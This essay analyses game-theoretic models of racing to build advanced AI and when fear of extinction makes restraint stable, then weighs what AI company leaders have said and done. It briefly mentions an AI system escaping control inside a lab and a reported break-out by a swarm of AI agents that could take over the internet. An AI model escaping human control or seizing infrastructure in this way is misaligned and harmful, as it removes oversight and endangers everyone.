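In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness can kill people only if that team wins. With ten equal teams, each wins a tenth of the time, so each has less to fear from its own carelessness than if there were only two. When D is 100 and nobody knows anyone's skill, going from two teams to ten raises the risk from 0% to 45%.

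*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. With three companies, that share is a third. More competitors make the share smaller, so each company races harder.

Gan compares what happens when three companies race with what happens under a common rule that sets the same speed for all of them and maximizes their joint payoff. In his main example, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

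These figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the speed and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets competition high enough for companies to choose that speed. In the same example, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between the two risks, even though each company still ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates. The contest explains less of the gap if the companies first start counting the whole danger. Averaged over both orders of making these changes, it explains 65%.

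If a catastrophe happens, the companies in Gan's model also lose only their commercial stake. An executive who put a high value on staying alive would have a further reason to slow down. But if only one company slows to the speed set by the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it is much less safe than if all three followed the rule.

### Different beliefs about the danger

People who fear extinction equally may disagree about whose AI would cause it. Tan considers a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it expects the rival to deploy anyway, going first has an extra benefit, which he calls the saviour premium:

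(rival's risk − own risk) × D

Suppose the player puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 15%. The premium is 5 when D is 100 and 50 when D is 1,000. When D is 1,000, the premium exceeds the cost of 9, so the player should go first even if AGI is worthless to it. This player races because it fears extinction, and greater fear would make it race harder.

If each side believes it is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. The premium also depends on the rival deploying anyway. Compared with a world where nobody deploys, the player's own 10% risk is still an expected loss of 100.

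Mistaken beliefs can lead to harm even when there is no prize for winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the action more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

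Suppose that launching a certain AI would do more harm than good, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should launch. The chance that at least one of them launches is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. If the five decided by majority vote, they would go wrong less than 1% of the time. The developer who launches has probably underestimated the danger, and may dread extinction as much as the others do.

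If developers all relied on the same evidence, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more developers would matter less. Developers could also reduce the curse by sharing what they know about the danger, although sharing what they know about each other's skill makes the race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people to hold back from acting alone. They concede that history doesn't clearly support it, and the post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises this as an objection. The objection is fair for most decisions, since people who defied the majority have often been right. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to record a case in which somebody acted alone and killed everyone.

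### Gambling from behind

A player can also race because waiting would mean almost certain defeat. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states compete to deploy a risky technology they are still learning to make safe. The trailing state may deploy too early if the two are bitter enemies and it is close enough to have a real chance of winning. Otherwise, it waits unless it catches up.

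An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the leader will soon have a safe system, and the laggard has a 5% chance of overtaking it if it waits. If the laggard instead deploys its unfinished system now, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, the system fails harmlessly and the leader wins.

With W at 10 and L at −10, waiting is worth −9 and deploying is worth −1 − 0.1 × D, so the laggard should gamble if D is below 80. If L is −50 instead, it should gamble if D is below 260. If L is −10 but the laggard is so far behind that deploying gives it only a 5% chance of winning, with the same 10% risk, it should gamble only if D is below 10.

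A developer that catches up in a race may become more careful, because it can then hope to win with a safer system. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that people who fall behind in a laboratory race take more risks.

Making the technology safer can increase the risk of catastrophe here. With D at 100 and L at −10, the laggard in the example waits, and there is no risk of catastrophe. If researchers reduce the danger of its unfinished system from 10% to 6%, the value of deploying rises from −11 to −7.4, which is better than L, so the laggard deploys and everyone faces a 6% risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this response can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safety improvements when states are not yet deploying their riskiest technology. If researchers could reduce the danger to 1%, the laggard would still deploy, but everyone would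 face only a 1% risk.

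## When does fear of extinction make restraint stable?

Restraint is stable if neither side gains by abandoning it alone. The states in Tan's model never reach stable restraint because each assumes the other will deploy. In most models where both sides can hold back, enough fear of catastrophe makes a joint pause stable. These models differ on how much fear is enough and on whether it also makes a joint race unstable. If a joint race remains stable, two sides that fear catastrophe can still end up racing.

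### Careful or accelerated development

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means shifting resources away from safety. The first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerated, both lose c, which covers misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other country's chance falls to x.

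A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its own chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. The joint baseline is an equilibrium if the value of that improvement is smaller than the cost:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c

If the left side is larger, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. Accelerating then gains 0.25 × 80, or 20. In the table, accelerating corresponds to racing and the baseline corresponds to pausing.

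| c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Stag Hunt |
| 1,000 | −920 | 60 | −940 | −960 | Stag Hunt |

Joint acceleration is an equilibrium in every row, however large c becomes, because a country whose rival accelerates will lose c whatever it does. But greater fear reduces the trust that restraint requires. With these numbers, a country should stay at the baseline if it thinks the chance that its rival will also stay there is above 20/c, which is 67% when c is 30 and 2% when c is 1,000.

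Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic in their model because they assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. They list this assumption among the things that later work could change. If everyone lost 10 when one country accelerated and 35 when two did, the example would have the payoffs of Chicken.

Countries also give up little by restraining themselves in this model, because AGI arrives even if both are careful. Suppose instead that restraint meant nobody built AGI, and that this outcome was worth 0. A country that broke the pause would be certain to be first and would receive 100, so c would have to be above 100, instead of 20, to deter it.

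### Deciding again and again

Countries can change their policies from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose in every round until AGI arrives. If both knew which round would be the last, they would accelerate in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the threat of future acceleration can deter a country from accelerating now. Each country can stay at the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerate in every later round.

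Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that cheats accelerates alone for only one round before its rival responds. Its advantage is worth 20 if AGI arrives in that round, so it gains 2 on average. If ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace, the joint baseline is stable when c is above 2, compared with 20 when the countries chose only once.

The result depends on how quickly countries notice cheating. The next table extends the example to slower detection.

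| Rounds before the rival responds | Restraint is stable if c is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 13 |
| The rival never responds | 20 |

Earnings from ordinary products can make restraint more or less stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that if AGI is likely to be many rounds away, cooperation is possible as long as both countries earn more in the meantime by being careful than by accelerating. It seems at least as likely to me that they would earn more by accelerating, since faster development usually means better products sooner. If accelerating earned a country an extra 1 in every round, c would have to be above 11 instead of 2 for restraint to be stable, even with detection after a single round.

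Root models the rivalry between the United States and China and finds that repetition makes the rivalry less stable. In a single round, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's dominant policy is to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" (which come with AGI breakthroughs), repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition increases the instability. Repetition might not help partly because a threat to retaliate later doesn't deter an attacker if the victim may be unable to retaliate by then.

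Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, in which the danger from misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AGI to others accumulates over time. He has in mind an effort to stop AGI from spreading, which two countries could support without giving up their own projects.

### A moratorium that somebody can win

In the models so far, both sides are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead of the other, and they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Four quantities determine what the states do:

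- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead, which is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost C is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, if a safe win is worth 1.
- Uncertainty, written σ, determines how much a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

The paper describes σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In its formulas, however, one of the two states always builds it, so a higher σ only makes the winner depend more on chance.

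Roussel and colleagues give a state that races and wins a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of control. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which removes the danger but slows the state down.

Suppose that the states are level, the winner's advantage is 1 and σ is 0.1. If one races and the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning is

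1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) = 82%

The pausing state still wins 18% of the time. The four payoffs are:

- R (both pause): 0.5
- T (racing alone): 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)
- S (pausing alone): 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15 × C
- P (both race): 0.425 − 0.15 × C

| C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag Hunt |
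| 10 | −0.53 | 0.5 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

A joint pause becomes stable when C is above about 1.6, but pausing is best whatever the rival does only when C is above about 8.9. The paper calls the three situations, from lowest C to highest, Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They come in this order because a second racer adds some danger, but much less than the first. Two racers cause a catastrophe 15% of the time. A lone racer causes one 12% of the time, which is lower because its careful rival sometimes finishes first.

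The threshold of 1.6 requires more fear than it seems to, because the model measures C relative to losing the race. Compared with a joint pause, winning is a gain of 0.5, while a catastrophe at that threshold is a loss of about 2.1, or four times the gain. At the higher threshold, the loss is nearly nineteen times the gain.

Both thresholds fall if there is less to win or if haste is less decisive:

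| Winner's advantage | σ | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The paper presents these results as a case for a moratorium, but in the model a state that pauses is still building superintelligence and may finish first. In a real moratorium, it would have no chance of winning. Suppose that a pausing state always loses to a racer, and that a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state. A joint pause is then stable once C is above 2.3, which is not much higher than before. But against a rival who races, racing is now better than pausing by 0.425, whatever C is. Safe Harmony therefore no longer occurs, and even two states that greatly fear extinction would have to trust each other to pause.

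The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper accepts that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but argues that governments increasingly perceive the danger.

### When one side is ahead

A lead changes what each state stands to gain by racing. The frontrunner will probably win anyway, so racing gains it little and adds danger, while the laggard will probably lose unless it races. The next table uses the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with the winner's advantage set to 1 and σ set to 0.1.

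| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | A joint pause is an equilibrium if C is above | A joint pause is the only equilibrium if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A wider gap makes a joint pause harder to achieve at first, because the laggard must be more afraid before it will stop trying to catch up. But once the laggard is afraid enough, the two states need less trust. At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does if C is above about 1.4, so the laggard has no reason to worry that the frontrunner will keep racing while it pauses.

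When the gap is 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The paper calls this fourth situation Subversion. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard accepts a 6% risk of catastrophe. If C is 3, the frontrunner still does better by pausing, with a payoff of 0.45 compared with 0.30 if it races too.

### Companies that lose only their profits

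The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about profit, so the only loss they count from a disaster is the permanent end of their profits. They may still hold back, because a company whose profits are growing has valuable future profits to lose.

Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can speed up again whenever it likes. Safety research and government preparations advance at a fixed speed g, and the *safety threshold* is how far they have got. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes that point, a disaster can strike at any time, and the danger may grow as the company moves further beyond the threshold. A company "paces" if it advances at speed g.

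Suppose that g is 0.5, so that safety advances half as fast as a racing company. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α of 2 and shrink with its rival's capability at a rate β of 1. Two comparisons then determine the outcome:

- If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), or 0.5.
- If one company slows to the pace of safety while its rival races, the growth of its profits falls by (1 − g) × α, or 1.

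The opposing factor is the *hazard*, the rate at which disasters occur. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within one unit of time, and a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance. Because the hazard can increase during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much to the companies as it is under the actual hazard.

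The table uses their formulas with a discount rate of 3, the rate in their examples. It gives the value of each company's future as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time.

| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | pacing |

When the hazard is below 0.5, the companies prefer the race despite the danger. Between 0.5 and 1, they would both be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one company has a small lead and could pace until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace too, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, so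 it races. Above 1, a leader gains from pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows down, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

These hazards are so high because profits in the example grow very fast. If α and β were a tenth as large, the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.1. Faster safety research also lowers the cutoffs, because pacing then slows growth less. With the original α and β and a g of 0.8, they would be 0.2 and 0.4.

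The companies would hold back at a much lower hazard if the people running them counted their own deaths as a loss. Suppose that, besides ending all future profits, a disaster counts as an extra loss equal to one unit of time's profit at the rate the company is earning when the disaster strikes. Two companies would then prefer pacing together to racing together at any hazard above about 0.14, instead of 0.5. If the extra loss were ten times as large, a hazard of 0.02 would be enough.

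Restraint also depends on where the companies start. If they are already far beyond the safety threshold, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same numbers as before, two tied companies would wait at most about 0.12 units of time, or six or seven weeks if the unit is a year, and would race if safety needed longer. These companies are very impatient, and more patient ones would wait longer. But the model gives no reason to expect a pause from companies that think safety research is hopelessly behind.

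### How long can a rival hide its progress?

In the model so far, each company immediately sees what the other is doing. But AI companies can use their most advanced systems internally for months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a system and releasing it. Until the release, the rival doesn't know about the system, and the system neither earns money nor causes disasters.

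A company that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can react, and keeps it when the rival starts racing too. The longer the rival takes to react (the lag), the bigger the lead. The next table shows the longest lag at which neither company would gain by cheating, calculated from the formulas above with a constant hazard and the same numbers as before.

| Effective hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
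|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

If time is measured in years, companies facing a hazard of 0.6 can trust each other to hold back only if they learn about new systems within about a month. At a hazard of 0.9, seven months is soon enough. A worse danger makes up for slower detection because a cheater expects less time to enjoy its lead. However, everyone racing is also an equilibrium, however short or long the detection lag, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

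The assumption that a hidden system is harmless may be wrong, since the system could escape human control inside the laboratory. Secret racing would then put the cheater itself in danger sooner, which might discourage cheating. But people at a company that kept to the agreed pace could also die in a disaster caused by a system they didn't know existed.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them. What outsiders check also matters. According to Gan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. In his model, it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before by going faster.

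### Stopping for good

A company that can restart its project at any time may find it hard to convince a rival that it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent. Two companies advance together, the danger rises as they advance, and each decides when to stop. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

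If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop in the end, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profits from going further. At some level of technology, a company whose rival had stopped for good would want to stop too. The first to stop at that level knows that the other will see this and follow, so neither has to trust the other, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In the single-round model of Abraham and colleagues, no amount of fear could stop the joint race from being an equilibrium.

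Rivalry still makes companies stop later. In one of the paper's examples, companies stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they split the market evenly regardless of what they do. If the more advanced company wins a larger share, they continue until the hazard reaches somewhere between about 0.43 and 0.8.

This result can fail if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps racing and endangering them both. If the news travels slowly enough, there can be an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If it travels quickly enough, both companies stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they may go too far while each waits to hear that the other has stopped.

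Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival of being "crazy", meaning that it will race no matter what. In this version, the danger is great enough from the start for each company to want to stop if the other does. The outcome depends on how much they trust each other to be rational:

- With little trust, they race until disaster strikes.
- With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster strikes.
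- With great trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate. If a company will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting to find out, so it may not stop first. If both companies reason this way, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

### What the two sides know and believe

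The models make different assumptions about what the players can see, how alike they are and what they believe:

| Model | When each side sees what the other does | How the sides can differ | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | never in the single round; after every round in repeated play | they are alike | the same |
| Roussel and colleagues | never | one can be ahead | the same |
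| Fudenberg and Koh, with pauses that can end | at once, or after a fixed lag | one can be ahead | the same |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with permanent stops | at once, or after a random delay | they are alike | the same about the danger; they may doubt each other's rationality |

In all four models, the two sides agree about how dangerous the technology is, which is probably the least realistic assumption the models share. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both suggest that later models include differing beliefs about the danger.

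In the example with A at 100 and B at 20, suppose one country expects to lose 1,000 from acceleration and the other expects to lose 10. In a single round, the second country accelerates because it gains 20 and expects to lose only 10, and the first also accelerates, however afraid it is.

If the countries choose again in every round, quick detection can keep both countries to a joint baseline even though they disagree. The second country counts extinction as a loss of 10. That is enough to keep it careful if its rival would respond to cheating within five rounds, because the loss only has to exceed 8.2. If the response would take ten rounds, the loss would have to exceed 13, so the second country cheats.

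This relies on the first country carrying out its threat to accelerate. In this model, it has no reason to hesitate because joining the race adds no danger. If joining added enough danger, the threat would not be credible, as in the game of Chicken.

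## What do the words and actions of AI companies show?

D, the size of the loss in a catastrophe, is an input to the models. Real executives may not know their own D, and outsiders can only infer it from what executives say and what they give up.

### Four reasons to keep building

An executive who says that AI could kill everyone and goes on building it may have any of four reasons:

- Indifference: the executive doesn't count the loss, or counts only the harm to the company.
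- Inevitability: the executive counts the loss but thinks the risk will exist whoever builds AI.
- The prize: the executive counts the loss but expects a safe win to bring enough money, power, fame or medical progress to justify the risk.
- Disbelief: the executive doesn't really think the risk is serious and has another purpose in mentioning it.

An executive with any of the four reasons would race as long as rivals do, so we learn little about which reason applies from the fact that companies are racing. The reasons differ in what the executive would do if circumstances changed.

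| Reason | If every rival verifiably stopped | If the danger proved greater than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | keep building | slow down only if the company stood to lose |
| Inevitability | stop | press harder for a joint pause |
| The prize | keep building, perhaps more slowly | stop once the risk outweighed the prize |
| Disbelief | keep building | doubt the evidence |

No AI company has yet seen all its rivals stop, so the available evidence is what executives say they would do, what they wrote when they didn't expect the public to read it, and what they have sacrificed. A sacrifice is good evidence of fear if a company would have refused to make it had it cared only about lawsuits, regulation, its reputation and the security of its systems.

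### What executives say about the danger

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run xAI and Meta, did not. The signers gave up little by signing, because the statement doesn't commit them to anything.

Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% may not refer to extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote him as giving these odds that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include a war or a pandemic that most people survive. If he did mean extinction, and if his company alone decided whether to run the risk, going ahead at 25% would imply that he thinks extinction is at most three times as bad as a safe win is good.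 But Anthropic has rivals, so we can't infer this ratio from his choice to build.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilization, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis has called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." More recently he has said only that the chance of doom is not zero. SiliconANGLE reports that he also worries that people frightened of losing control of AI will give up too much liberty. Someone with this worry values a joint pause (R) less, because somebody would have to enforce it, and so may prefer racing even if they fear extinction just as much.

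Scher and colleagues also report that Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he launched xAI the same year. Zuckerberg's conduct is easier to explain because he has not presented extinction as a serious risk. In September 2026, according to ETV Bharat, he implied that AI companies did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

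Sceptics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that every announcement since 2019 has carried the same message, that the technology is frightening and the companies should be regulated. It is reasonable to suspect this of anything a company publishes in the month it sells shares. But advertising explains less well why Altman wrote about extinction when he had no AI company, or why worried researchers give up well-paid jobs.

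Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle whether its executives count extinction as a loss to themselves. It spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, but CBS News quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Securities law punishes companies for hiding risks, so an executive who privately dismissed extinction might still let the lawyers include it. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly.

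The prospectus gives more detail on losses that even a company with no fear of extinction would want to avoid. According to Ortutay, it warns that if safety measures don't keep up with the models, the results could include accidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. It adds that a serious accident at any leading AI company could hurt Anthropic's business through public backlash and sweeping new rules. So even a shareholder who is indifferent to extinction has a reason to want Anthropic's rivals to be careful.

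### Why they say they go on

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

Only the argument about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do, and it would no longer hold if those states stopped too. If everyone else paused, the benefits would be just as attractive and safe development just as possible, so Amodei's account suggests that he would want to keep building. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say so plainly. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that the answer is no.

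Amodei also argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers work, and is not a fixed chance like a roll of the dice. He thinks a careful company can make the whole industry safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

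A person who believed this would build AI even if they cared enormously about human survival and didn't care about winning. Their reasoning would be similar to the idea behind Tan's saviour premium, except that Anthropic would make its rivals safer instead of replacing them. But Amodei concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. No one has measured either effect. If Anthropic's example lowered the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points and the faster pace raised it by 6, the world would be safer without Anthropic.

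Amodei also cares about the prize, and money is only part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

This is a weak reason not to slow down, as is the hope of escaping old age. About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI would save all of them, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

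OpenAI's reasons have changed more over time. The Decoder describes an earlier essay in which Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defended building superintelligence despite the risks, within limits set democratically by the public. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman admitted this was "not a natural position" for him.

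The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that an essay concludes OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this means OpenAI would give up any prize to avoid a catastrophe. But a promise never to choose certain disaster is easy to make, and this one doesn't specify how large a risk of losing control the company would accept.

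The Free Press Journal also reports an earlier post in which Altman named two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. Someone who fears both has a reason to race even against a rival whose AI is perfectly safe, because the rival's safe win (L) would be a disaster too.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

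Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

This is the inevitability argument, stated plainly, and Altman wrote it months before OpenAI existed and years before it had a product to advertise. It is good evidence against disbelief, but not perfect. Musk was already known for his warnings about AI and could pay for a laboratory, so Altman had a reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Musk has justified joining the race himself in the same way, saying in effect that it would happen without him.

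Another email shows OpenAI's founders struggling over who would control AGI. In September 2017, during negotiations over control of a new for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI, although they had started OpenAI partly to keep Hassabis from creating an AGI dictatorship. He also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it related to his political goals.

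If the founders feared a rival's victory this much, they may have raced mainly because L was very low. The email also suggests that they suspected one another of wanting power. Neither fear of a rival nor a desire for power requires indifference to extinction, and someone who sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe might still have easily believed that he was the safest person to control AI.

The belief that AI will arrive anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Altman and Musk helped start OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each new company gave the others another rival to keep up with. Any one founder could correctly say that the race would go on without him, but the race would have been smaller if all of them had stayed out.

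### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for developing more dangerous models, that it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Inevitability explains this change well. A company far ahead of its rivals can stop for a while without letting a less careful one overtake it, so its pause makes the world safer. If a company level with its rivals pauses, it may only give them the lead. But a company that feared only losing customers would also want to pause only when far ahead, because it would then lose few of them.

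Anthropic's rule also leaves out the case of Chicken, in which a frightened player should give way to a rival who races. The rule makes sense for someone who thinks one more careful company adds little danger or even reduces it. Amodei seems to think this about Anthropic, but he also writes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Tech Trenches dismisses Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did, arguing that the company would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse. In a Stag Hunt, though, a frightened player should make exactly this kind of conditional promise. An insincere player can make it just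 as easily, so the better test is whether a company helps to get every rival to slow down.

Many employees of AI companies seem to want the option of slowing AI development. On 28 July, 1,134 people at leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signers. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they don't ask for one now.

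The signers say that competitive pressure keeps any one laboratory from slowing alone. Axios calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but the same would be true in a Stag Hunt. The signers' words would show a Prisoner's Dilemma only if they also said they would break a joint slowdown that the others kept to. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive", which sounds more like a Stag Hunt.

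Reputation may explain why some famous people signed, but it can't explain why others signed anonymously. A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes 267 anonymous signers, almost a quarter of the total. They gained no public credit, and their employers couldn't reward them for signing. They also took little risk, so their signatures show that they were worried, but not how much they would give up.

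OpenAI supported the letter as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text, which says that AI progress may become so fast that the world will need to pace it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the letter is weaker evidence of a staff revolt than it might seem. He also had less to lose from it than outsiders might think, because a rule that slowed every company equally would leave OpenAI's position unchanged. OpenAI had already written in its published principles that it expected periods when it would have to solve serious safety problems together with governments and other developers "before proceeding further".

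### A call to slow down, and the replies

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now wanted companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a recent break-out by a swarm of AI agents made him fear that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

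One would expect a change of mind after new evidence from someone who counts extinction as a loss to himself and had thought the risk acceptable. But it doesn't prove that he fears extinction. The first damage he describes is hundreds of billions of dollars, and the chief executive of an AI company has ordinary reasons to fear being blamed for that.

He proposed that every leading company first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but it wanted others to act with it on the other two steps.

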